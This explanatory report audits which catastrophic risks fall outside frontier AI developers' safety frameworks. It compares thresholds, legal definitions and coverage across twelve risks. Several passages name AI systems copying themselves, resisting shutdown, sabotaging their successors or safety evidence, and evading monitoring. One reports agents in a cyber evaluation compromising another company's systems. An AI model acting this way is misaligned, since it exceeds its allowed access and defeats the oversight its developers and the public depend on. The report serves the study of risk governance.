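# Which catastrophic risks fall between the scopes of AI developers' safety frameworks

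## What AI developers' safety frameworks are and how a risk can fall outside them

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer (a company that trains general-purpose models at or near the frontier of capability) sets out which severe risks it tests its most capable models for and what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. Risks of mass death, enormous economic damage, or a lasting loss of human control over AI systems are usually called catastrophic risks, though each company sets a somewhat different threshold.

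Each developer chooses which risks its framework covers and applies the framework to its own models, so a catastrophic risk can fall outside every framework. Following one model through one framework from start to finish makes it easier to see where this can happen.

### From threat model to release

The work starts with a threat model, which describes a path by which a model could lead to severe harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes two ways to build one in its report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Analysts can start with a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that sets off a financial crisis, and ask how a model could help cause it, or they can start with something models can do and work out what harm could follow. In one threat model from OpenAI's *Preparedness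 Framework* (2025), a lone actor breaks into military or industrial systems, or into OpenAI itself, using a model that can find and exploit flaws in practically any software.

The developer uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI sets two for each risk it tracks. A model at the High level would significantly worsen an existing danger, while one at the Critical level would create a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can, without human intervention, find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many hardened, real-world critical systems. A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about, and a hardened system is one whose owners have strengthened its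 defenses. A model also reaches Critical if, given only a broad goal, it can devise new strategies for attacking hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish.

OpenAI next evaluates the model, starting with automated tests. It chooses in advance which scores would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. It can then commission slower work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses and give it the best supporting software available, because a capable attacker would try to do the same. Even so, OpenAI treats the result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

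An OpenAI model called Astra went through this process in the summer of 2026. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Some of those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT‑5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level.

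A model that crosses a threshold needs matching safeguards. OpenAI plans for harm by malicious users and for harm that a model does without anyone asking it to. To guard against malicious users, it trained Astra to refuse more reliably. In tests that used jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model past its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT‑5.6 Sol. OpenAI also limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. To guard against harmful acts by the model itself, it added monitors that check Astra's reasoning and actions and stop anything that looks unauthorised.

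The framework also commits OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. After agents in a cyber evaluation compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and held the largest runs back for longer. Whether this satisfied the commitment is a question of compliance, which is separate from whether the framework covers a given risk. A developer can comply fully with its framework while a grave risk falls outside it.

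The last step is the decision to deploy. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject it, with oversight from a board committee. OpenAI released the model on 3 September 2026 as GPT‑6 Astra, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) repeats the Critical rating. A model that crosses a capability threshold can therefore still be released, depending on a second judgement about how much risk remains with the safeguards in place.

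In this report, a framework fully covers a risk when it names the risk, sets a threshold for it and ties safeguards to that threshold. OpenAI's framework does all three for cyberattacks. Many other risks get only one or two of these elements, or none.

### How the frameworks spread

The idea came from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, in 2023. Anthropic published the first policy on 19 September of that year. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the policy defined levels of capability and the protections each would need, and Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place in time. OpenAI published a trial version of its own framework a few months later.

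At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from places including the United States, China and the Middle East pledged to adopt safety frameworks, as a couple of companies had already done. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains the pledge. According to a UK government press release, in the extreme case the companies would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. Four more companies joined later.

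METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve policies published by December 2025, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA, so at least eight of the twenty signatories had published none. METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve.

Most of this remains voluntary, but the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of these practices into law. California, for instance, now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework. As a result, a company may have two documents with different scopes. OpenAI wrote a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European requirements. It lists harmful manipulation, such as influence operations and election interference,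 as a risk category, while OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves out persuasion. But OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation in the newer document as exploratory and sets no capability levels for it, although it does for cyberattack.

The frameworks also change often, so any list of what they omit needs a date. Anthropic's current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and was its fifth that year. The Google DeepMind (2025) framework gained a new tier of "tracked capability levels" in April 2026. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise its framework.

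### What an assessment of one model misses

In nearly all of this activity, a developer is checking whether one of its own models has reached a threshold on its list. OpenAI applies its framework to any of its new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a threshold its existing safeguards do not already address. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic issues a Risk Report every three to six months on "the risks of Anthropic's models and actions". Both arrangements make sense because a company can test, restrict or withdraw its own products but not anyone else's.

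Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that the overall level of catastrophic risk depends on what several developers do, and gives that as its reason for separating what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. OpenAI's advisory group considers comparable models from other companies when it judges a release's marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds given the models that already exist. Other developers' systems are therefore part of the assessment, but only as background to a decision about OpenAI's own model.

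Developers who consider only the marginal risk a model adds to what is already available can miss a gradual rise in total risk, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose ten developers each release a model that makes some kind of attack slightly easier than it was the month before. Each finds only a small difference between its model and what is already available, so no model crosses a threshold, but the total danger may have grown a great deal. The Forum regards the choice between a fixed and a moving baseline as an open problem, because a fixed baseline can hold back a careful company while careless ones proceed.

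A catastrophic risk can fall outside a system built like this in three ways.

**No framework lists the risk.** For example, the threat models METR tabulated for the twelve policies don't include a small group using AI systems to seize control of a state. A developer with no threat model for a risk sets no threshold for it and doesn't test for it under the framework, so it has no test result that could delay a release.

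**Some developers list a risk and others do not.** Google DeepMind includes harmful manipulation in its framework, while OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. One company's threshold does not cover a competitor's model, so even when a risk is well known, a person who wants to do harm can look for a model whose developer does not list it.

**Developers list the risk, but it arises in a form that assessing a single model does not catch.** A group could plan a biological attack with one company's model and get laboratory help from an altered copy of another's, although neither model reached the threshold when its developer tested it. Such a copy can exist because some models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters, run them and change them. A person or company that changes a model is called a downstream modifier, and may never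 have published a safety framework.

Risks in this last group arise in several ways. A single model can have moderate abilities in two areas that together create a risk neither area's test would flag. OpenAI recognises one such case in its framework, where strong cyber skills combined with the ability to act alone for long periods could let a model get around the company's monitoring. In other cases, the model has changed since its developer examined it, or the harm comes from systems that belong to different companies. When OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, it expects to include fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, in its tests. That is a sensible precaution, but it depends on how well the developer predicts what others will later do with the model.

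These distinctions matter because each kind of gap needs a different fix. Someone has to write a threat model for a risk that no developer lists. If some developers already list a risk, the analysis exists and the others need to adopt it. Most lists now include biological weapons, so adding another entry would do little about the biological attack in the example. Addressing it requires changing what gets tested and who tests it.

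### The defence of narrow scope

Developers deliberately limit their frameworks to a handful of severe risks and rely on usage policies, ordinary product safety work and the law to deal with the rest. This is a serious answer to the complaint that the frameworks leave things out. The Frontier Model Forum describes frameworks as an extra layer of scrutiny on top of a company's wider risk management, for dangers that could do immense harm quickly and perhaps irreversibly. It compares this approach with practice in nuclear energy and finance, where organisations also separate the risks they can manage routinely from those that need exceptional precautions.

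There are practical reasons to limit a framework's scope. Its strongest measures, stopping a model's training or keeping a finished model off the market, are very expensive, so attaching them to every harm a chatbot can do would not be sensible. They also need a trigger that testers can recognise, and a working exploit is much easier to define than damage to public debate. Anthropic says that its policy "is not designed to be comprehensive", that it wants to keep the document to the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and that its usage policy and its research on societal impacts address other concerns. OpenAI gives a similar account of persuasion. It prohibits the use of its products to manipulate political views, investigates influence operations, and believes that many of the remaining problems need society-wide solutions.

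This defence seems right for harms below the catastrophic bar. An individual fraud or a discriminatory hiring tool can be a serious wrong without being a reason to halt a training run, and other rules exist for both. The defence is weaker where a risk could be catastrophic but developers leave it out because it is slow or hard to measure. Even if society should deal with such a risk, somebody still has to check whether anyone is doing so.

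A usage policy is weakest against harms that extend beyond one company. A developer can enforce its policy by monitoring and closing its own customers' accounts, but it has no such control over a person running an altered open-weight model on private hardware or over the users of a competitor's product.

In August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It described closer monitoring, stronger evidence of alignment (that a model behaves as its makers intend) and tighter security throughout training. These changes extend the company's protection to earlier stages of a model's life, but they do not add new kinds of catastrophe to its list, and they still cover only OpenAI's own models.

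## Deciding which risks the frameworks should be checked against

Whether a framework has gaps depends on what an auditor compares it with. An auditor who treats a developer's own categories as the complete list will find no gaps. So before reading any framework, the auditor has to decide how severe a harm must be to count, what kinds of risk belong on the list, and where the list should come from.

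### How severe the harm must be

Published definitions of catastrophe differ widely. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning", for the worst harms that advanced AI might do, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic gives no number of deaths. The closest its policy comes is a footnote on new chemical and biological weapons, which concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19, which killed millions.

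OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI set this threshold high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

California's SB 53, the law that requires large developers to publish frameworks, has a much lower bar. The enacted text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a page in an online archive of AI laws. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will play a material part in "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people". Alternatively, the model could contribute to "damage to, or loss of, property" worth over $1 billion. The harm must arise from "a single incident". The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

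- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The European Union's AI Act defines "systemic risk" without figures. The risk must be specific to the most capable general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. As quoted by Emergo by UL, a consultancy for medical device makers, the definition also requires that the risk "can be propagated at scale across the value chain". The value chain consists of the companies that build on, sell and use a model.

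Suppose an extortion gang tells a model to disable a European country's hospital network, and the model carries out the attack unsupervised. The disruption kills 300 patients and causes $4 billion in damage.

SB 53 covers the risk of such an event because 300 deaths is well above its threshold of 50, however the $4 billion divides between property damage and lost business. OpenAI's definition of severe harm excludes it, because 300 deaths is fewer than "thousands" and $4 billion is far less than "hundreds of billions". Anthropic's wording, read plainly, almost certainly excludes it too, since a disaster in one country's hospitals would not destabilise global systems. The event probably counts under the EU definition, but that definition has no numerical threshold, so a regulator would have to argue the point.

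Now suppose the model attacks 300 small clinics one at a time over a year, and each attack kills one patient and does about $13 million of damage. The totals are the same, but no single attack comes near SB 53's thresholds. The law no longer covers the risk, unless a court treats the whole campaign as one "incident", a term the Act does not define. The EU definition does not require a single incident, and its condition about spreading along the value chain fits repeated harm at least as well as sudden harm. OpenAI's and Anthropic's definitions don't require a single incident either, and they exclude the campaign only because its total harm is too small.

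| Definition | One attack: 300 deaths, $4 billion | 300 attacks with the same total |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's plain meaning | Almost certainly outside | Almost certainly outside |
| OpenAI's "severe harm" | Outside | Outside |
| California's SB 53 | Inside | Outside, unless the campaign is one incident |
| EU "systemic risk" | Probably inside | Probably inside |

California's legislators considered a broader version of the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill as it stood in July 2025, gives a threshold of 100 people harmed in a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The clinic attacks would very likely have counted under that wording, because one gang's year of extortion looks like a course of conduct and it had 300 victims. The final law halved the threshold but dropped "scheme, or course of conduct", the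 words that covered campaigns.

The July bill also covered a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", whereas the enacted law covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. If the gang had directed the hospital attack step by step, then on a plain reading the law would not cover it, even with 300 deaths in a day. From 2027 California's Department of Technology must recommend annual updates to the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but the law does not provide for a regular review of the definition of "catastrophic risk".

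The hospital attack is severe enough for OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework but not for its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with these laws, and it includes risks of more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident. For harm to people, it mentions only fatalities, while the law also counts serious injuries. An attack that seriously injured 200 people and killed nobody would therefore meet the law's figure but not OpenAI's, although OpenAI presents its figures as examples of severe harm and may not mean them as a limit.

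Other thresholds fall in between. The Frontier Model Forum describes large-scale economic damage as tens of billions of dollars. It also cites the UK's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage.

OpenAI's figures are the most useful for a coverage check, provided that the auditor adds up the harm across incidents and over time. A developer can't easily dismiss a missing risk that could kill thousands of people, but it could fairly reply that a risk of 60 deaths belongs to ordinary product safety. Adding up the harm matters because 5,000 deaths in 5,000 places are as great a loss as 5,000 deaths in one. A lasting loss of human control has to qualify separately, since it could be permanent without causing deaths or economic damage that anyone could calculate.

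### Which kinds of risk to include

Many risks meet a severity threshold, and developers narrow them further. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. The Frontier Model Forum looks for four features that mostly overlap with these: heightened marginal risk, severity and scale, credibility, and velocity and irreversibility. Each criterion has a sensible purpose but also excludes risks that an auditor might want to keep.

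OpenAI considers a risk plausible only if it has an identifiable causal pathway from frontier AI to severe harm. The Forum adds that a risk can be credible even if it is unlikely. Requiring a pathway excludes pure speculation, but it also excludes dangers that nobody has studied yet, because working out a pathway takes time and expertise. Specialists were studying bioterrorism long before language models existed, so its pathways were worked out early.

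The requirement that a risk be measurable excludes dangers for which nobody can build a good test. In April 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities from its tracked list to a second list of "Research Categories", which it studies without setting the same thresholds. It said that building a bomb involves physical obstacles, such as getting fissile material, and that nuclear weapons development cannot be fully studied outside a classified setting. Neither reason makes a nuclear explosion less severe. Measurability is not one of the Forum's four features, so a risk could have all four and still fail OpenAI's requirement because the science of testing it is immature.

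The severity criterion excludes harms that are too small in total and, in practice, harms whose total nobody can estimate. OpenAI said that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria, and referred to its definition of severe harm. A manipulated election might lead to a war or to very little, and no one can estimate the death toll in advance. Google DeepMind faced the same uncertainty but added harmful manipulation to its framework five months later.

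A risk is net new if people could not have brought about the same outcome with the tools of about 2021. This criterion excludes old dangers in which AI plays only a small part. A government with enough police could already spy on its citizens in 2021, but OpenAI's comparison includes the scale of the harm, who causes it and what it costs. If AI let 50 officers carry out surveillance that once took 100,000, the risk would therefore be net new. On this reading, the criterion excludes fairly little. Its fixed date also avoids the risk creep that can come with the Forum's marginal risk criterion.

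The requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable probably excludes the most risks. If many hospitals used software built on one model, and it recommended slightly wrong drug doses that killed 6,000 patients over three years, the toll would meet OpenAI's figure for severe harm. But the risk appears to fail the criterion, because the harm is slow and the hospitals could end it by switching the software off. The Forum includes a similar feature because fast harms may give too little warning for anyone to respond. That is a good reason to take special care with fast harms, but a weaker one for assuming that someone will catch slow harms, since scattered deaths are hard to notice and a remedy helps only once somebody notices the problem.

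A risk must meet all five of OpenAI's criteria. If each criterion let through four in five candidates, independently of the others, only about a third would meet all five. OpenAI says the capabilities in its Research Categories, which do not meet all the criteria, "nonetheless have the potential to cause or contribute to severe harm". The criteria select risks suited to a framework of tests, thresholds and halts. They do not define catastrophe, and an auditor who used them as a definition would copy the developer's exclusions into the audit.

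They may also change when OpenAI revises its framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the text is from late 2023 and that the company now considers it a poor match for its newest models.

The EU's Code of Practice, which AI companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, starts from a fixed minimum and adds to it. Its first commitment, on the website artificialintelligenceact.eu, is to adopt a framework that keeps the systemic risks from a company's models acceptable. Companies must always assess four specified risks, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as:

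- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;
- loss of control;
- cyber offence;
- harmful manipulation.

Companies must then look for other risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes the procedure. A company lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, such as major accidents or harm to democratic processes. For each systemic risk it identifies, it develops scenarios of how the harm could occur. It then estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, decides whether the risk is acceptable and, if it is not, repeats the process with stronger safeguards.

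The EU's compulsory list includes manipulation, even though developers disagree about whether anyone can measure it. The wrong drug doses could be included as a risk to public health, even if the deaths came slowly. When companies assess a risk, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) expects them to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule the risk out.

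The weakness of the Code's procedure is that each company runs the search for further risks itself, for its own model. Two companies could both follow the procedure in good faith, and one might add a slow economic harm while the other found nothing beyond the four compulsory risks. The procedure is still a better source of candidate risks than any developer's criteria, but it does not produce one list that an auditor can hold every company to.

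### Where the list should come from

Checking the frameworks against the risks that developers already agree on would mainly measure how closely the companies agree with one another. The Frontier Model Forum sees consensus emerging around three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; advanced cyber threats; and advanced autonomous behaviour. All its members' frameworks include at least two of them.

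Two outside lists avoid this circularity because neither depends on what a developer can test or has promised to manage. The first version of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database, collected 777 risks from 43 earlier classifications in 2024. The repository has since grown, and it sorts risks into seven domains, from discrimination and privacy to failures of AI systems. The International AI Safety Report is much more selective and groups the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market.

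There is still a good case for a short list. The Forum argues that governments in many countries recognise the extreme risks in developers' frameworks, and that existing laws and norms sometimes apply to them, whereas people's views of other AI risks may depend more on culture. A short list also makes the work possible. Checking the twelve policies that METR compiled against 777 risks would take 9,324 judgements, compared with 144 for a list of twelve. The number of entries a framework covers also means little on the long list, because a pandemic and a privacy breach each count as one. A framework could cover five of the 777 entries and still address most of the expected deaths.

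The argument for a long list is that short lists tend to miss risks. The existing short lists have shared origins, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are complete. OpenAI drew partly on Meta's framework for its five criteria, the Forum's report surveys its own members' practice, and OpenAI built its compliance framework around the California and EU definitions. Omitting a risk is also a worse mistake than including an unnecessary one, because an extra entry wastes some of the auditor's time, while an omission can leave nobody watching for a catastrophe.

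Much of this disagreement goes away once an auditor distinguishes a framework from a checklist. Developers have good reason to add risks to a framework sparingly, because an entry there can stop a training run. Adding a risk to a checklist only requires someone to find out who, if anyone, is dealing with it. The sensible course is to search the long lists of risks and then check the frameworks against a short one.

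The list of risks to check the frameworks against should combine the outside lists with the EU's categories, merge duplicates, and leave out every risk whose worst case falls below the severity threshold. Plausibility is the only one of OpenAI's other criteria that should remain. Whether a harm is measurable, net new or sudden can help someone decide how to manage it, but doesn't affect whether it could kill thousands of people.

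### A checklist of twelve risks

The twelve risks below pass that test, and the following sections check whether the frameworks cover them. The right-hand column shows which of OpenAI's five criteria each risk would have most trouble meeting. For risks that OpenAI already tracks, it shows that they meet all five. The other entries are judgements that a developer could dispute.

| Risk | Worst case | Hardest criterion to meet |
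|---|---|---|
| 1. Biological weapons | An engineered disease causes a pandemic | Meets all five |
| 2. Chemical weapons | A small group releases a nerve agent in a crowded city | Meets all five |
| 3. Nuclear and radiological weapons | A state or group gets a weapon it could not have built alone | Measurable |
| 4. Cyberattacks on critical systems | Power, water, hospitals or payments fail for weeks | Meets all five |
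| 5. AI systems escaping human control | A system copies itself, gathers resources and resists shutdown | Measurable |
| 6. Sabotage by trusted AI systems | Systems inside AI companies or governments corrupt their successors or the evidence about their safety | Measurable |
| 7. Runaway AI research | Automated research produces dangerous abilities faster than people can respond | Meets all five |
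| 8. Mass manipulation | AI-driven campaigns bring down a democracy or start a conflict | Severe |
| 9. Seizure of power by a small group | A faction uses AI in place of the soldiers and officials it would otherwise have to persuade | Measurable |
| 10. Military escalation | AI advice or AI-controlled weapons turn a crisis into a major war | Measurable |
| 11. Accidental failure of essential services | Hospitals, grids or markets that rely on AI fail together, or do hidden damage for years | Instantaneous or irremediable |
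| 12. Gradual loss of human control over institutions | People hand over so many decisions that they can no longer take them back | Instantaneous or irremediable |

Some of the boundaries between entries are arbitrary. An auditor could merge chemical with biological weapons, as OpenAI does, or treat sabotage as an early stage of escape from human control. Each pair is separated here because a framework can address one risk and neglect the other. Entry 12 is the most open to challenge, since its pathway to catastrophe is long and critics can reasonably doubt that people would fail to correct course along the way. It is included because the loss could be permanent if they did fail.

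The list of twelve catastrophes excludes discrimination, copyright disputes and individual fraud because they do not meet the severity threshold. It also excludes altered models, combinations of moderate abilities and interactions between different companies' systems, because these are routes to harm rather than catastrophes themselves. Most of the twelve could happen by any of these routes, so the auditor has to check each risk by each route.

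## Recording what each developer's framework covers and excludes

With a checklist of twelve risks, an auditor can read each framework and write down what the developer has undertaken to do about each one. A simple yes or no would lose too much. Google and OpenAI both discuss nuclear weapons, for example, but Google sets a capability level for them and attaches safeguards to it, while OpenAI undertakes only to keep studying them. Five grades keep such cases apart:

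- **Full:** the developer sets a threshold for the risk and commits to applying safeguards, or to holding the model back, once a model reaches it.
- **Tracked only:** the developer undertakes to study, test or report on the risk but commits to no safeguard.
- **Named only:** the developer mentions the risk and undertakes nothing.
- **Absent:** the risk does not appear.
- **Excluded:** the developer writes that the framework does not deal with the risk.

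Almost all of these commitments are voluntary, so "commits" means only that the developer writes that it will do something, rather than that it will consider doing it or recommends that others do it. The labels conflict slightly with the companies' own terms. OpenAI's "Tracked Categories" and Google's "Tracked Capability Levels" count as Full here because both companies attach safeguards to them.

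If the wording supports two grades, the auditor should give the lower one and note the clause beside it. A developer can correct an undeserved Absent by pointing to a paragraph, but an undeserved Full can hide a gap for years. Excluded is not a worse grade than Absent. For example, when OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, it gave its reasons and named the policies that would address it instead, so outsiders can examine them.

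### Which version to read

Anthropic's policy is at version 3.4. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which earlier sections called Google DeepMind's framework, is at version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, appears to be still in force. OpenAI announced a revision in August 2026, but no new version seems to have appeared by early December. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, said the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, described separate safeguards for research, internal use and external release.

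In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical, the highest risk level. Astra then reached Critical in cybersecurity, and OpenAI released it in September without a new version in place. OpenAI had not promised an update, but version 2 does not fully specify safeguards for a Critical model. It only commits OpenAI to halting development until it has specified them. Readers have to consult OpenAI's separate posts about Astra to learn what protects the public from it.

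OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, needs its own column because its scope differs from that of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, and says the newer document applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties. Merging the two documents' grades would credit OpenAI with coverage that neither provides.

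METR's December 2025 collection is the natural starting point for the other nine companies it covers, such as Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Anthropic and Google have both replaced their frameworks since then, so the collection is too old to settle the nine companies' grades a year later. METR also notes that each policy reflects its own approach to risk, so an auditor can't infer one company's grades from another's. The Frontier Model Forum found that every member covers at least two of the Forum's three main domains. This suggests what to expect from Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, but it doesn't determine their grades.

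None of the twelve policies METR collected comes from a Chinese company, although at least one Chinese company signed the Seoul pledge. Chinese developers may still have written policies. A grade of Absent means that a developer's documents leave something out, so their grades should stay blank until someone has read their documents.

### The coverage table

The table shows how three developers' documents rate against the checklist. "Exploratory" means the developer has set a level but warns that it may change substantially.

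| Risk | Anthropic, policy 3.4 | Google, framework 3.1 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Biological weapons | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| 2. Chemical weapons | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| 3. Nuclear and radiological weapons | Absent | Full for weaker actors | Tracked only | Tracked only |
| 4. Cyberattacks on critical systems | Absent | Full | Full | Full |
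| 5. AI systems escaping human control | Named only | Full | Tracked only | Full, exploratory |
| 6. Sabotage by trusted AI systems | Tracked only | Full | Tracked only | Full, exploratory |
| 7. Runaway AI research | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| 8. Mass manipulation | Absent | Full, exploratory | Excluded | Tracked only |
| 9. Seizure of power by a small group | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
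| 10. Military escalation | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| 11. Accidental failure of essential services | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| 12. Gradual loss of human control over institutions | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

All three developers have thresholds and safeguards for biological weapons, chemical weapons and runaway AI research. None of them covers the last four risks.

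Two developers rated Full for the same risk may still act at different points. Four frameworks are rated Full for runaway AI research, but their thresholds are far apart. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. In its policy's example, a normal year triples both computing power and algorithmic efficiency, so effective scale grows 3 × 3 = 9 times, while a year at double speed brings growth of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

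OpenAI sets its Critical level at a superhuman research agent, or at a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, sustained for several months. That is a fivefold speed-up, compared with Anthropic's twofold, although the baselines differ. OpenAI's High level comes much earlier, when a model helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Google has one level for a model that can do the work of any of its AI research teams at comparable cost, and another for progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Because the second level has no figure, Google can act early, but outsiders can't tell when it should act.

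Safeguards differ as much as thresholds do. Anthropic sets two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches one if it could significantly help people with roughly an undergraduate science degree, and the other if it could stand in for one of the few hundred specialists able to design a new weapon. For these weapons, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving specific protections, including automated filters, controls on who may bypass them, and rewards for people who report ways around them. Google has eight entries marked "Full", the most in the table, but it often promises a procedure rather than a particular protection. Its staff develop safeguards, test them and submit the remaining risk to an internal governance body, and they might not choose the specific measures until a model has reached the threshold.

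Strictly applied, the scheme grades Anthropic as Tracked only for sabotage, the grade the company would have most reason to dispute. Anthropic sets a threshold for systems that have wide access to sensitive assets and some capacity for subterfuge, and that could plausibly raise the odds of a later catastrophe by sabotaging their surroundings. But since version 3.0, its policy has separated the company's own plans from its recommendations to the industry. Its plan for sabotage is to describe its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the level of risk in its Risk Reports. Code review, access restrictions and tests for sabotage ability are among the recommendations, which Anthropic expects to meet but will not guarantee. The grade is a little unfair to a company that is open about what it can't promise, since others may have made commitments they can't keep.

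Three other grades rest on close readings:

- Anthropic gets Named only for escape from human control because it recommends that developers show their models are unlikely to cause catastrophe on their own. It sets no level for self-copying or resistance to shutdown.
- Anthropic gets Absent for seizure of power, although it recommends controls on malicious insiders "up to and including the company's CEO" once AI can automate research. That clause is about catastrophic harm in general, and doesn't mention taking over a state.
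- Google gets Absent for gradual loss of control, although it mentions "structural risks" from automated research. The phrase is too general to credit to any one entry.

OpenAI's Full rating for chemical weapons also has a weakness. The company prioritizes biological tests, reasoning that biological weapons could do more harm, and uses the results to decide whether a model has reached High or Critical for biology and chemistry together. A model with unusual skill in chemistry but ordinary skill in biology could therefore stay below the threshold.

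### One grade in full: cyberattacks at Anthropic

The most surprising entry is "Absent" for cyberattacks in Anthropic's framework, because OpenAI and Google both treat cyberattacks as one of their main concerns. Checking this entry properly takes several steps.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, the previous major version, took effect in May 2025. It listed cyber operations as a capability that needed "significant investigation", including skills such as finding new chains of zero-day exploits, writing complex malware and running network intrusions that are hard to detect. Anthropic said it would consult experts, test its models before or after release, and consider giving some users more access than others. It set no threshold, partly because the same skills might help defenders, but said it aimed to determine one in a future version. We therefore classify cyber operations under version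 2.2 as Tracked only.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework has four thresholds: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. None is specifically for cyberattacks, but two could cover some of them. The misalignment threshold could cover a model that attacked its own developer's systems, but not a criminal using a model to attack a power grid. At the automated research threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers show that no user will become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. This would include harm from a cyberattack, but a model could become a very dangerous hacking tool well before it could replace Anthropic's research staff. Anthropic also says it can't commit to following this recommendation on its own.

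In each Risk Report, Anthropic must explain how it chose the threats it assesses, and must include at least those in the policy. It can add cyberattacks, but the policy doesn't require it to, and analyzing them in one report would not oblige it to do so in the next. The conditions for publishing an extra analysis between reports refer to chemical and biological weapons, misalignment and automated research.

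Anthropic also maintains a separate document for California's SB 53. A footnote in version 3.4 says that the company deals with such laws in "separate compliance frameworks". OpenAI's equivalent document describes how the company manages catastrophic risks as SB 53 defines them, and that definition includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. So Anthropic's document almost certainly addresses cyberattacks in some form. The auditor should check whether it sets a level for them, what happens at that level, and whether it also covers attacks that a person directs step by step, which the statute appears to leave out.

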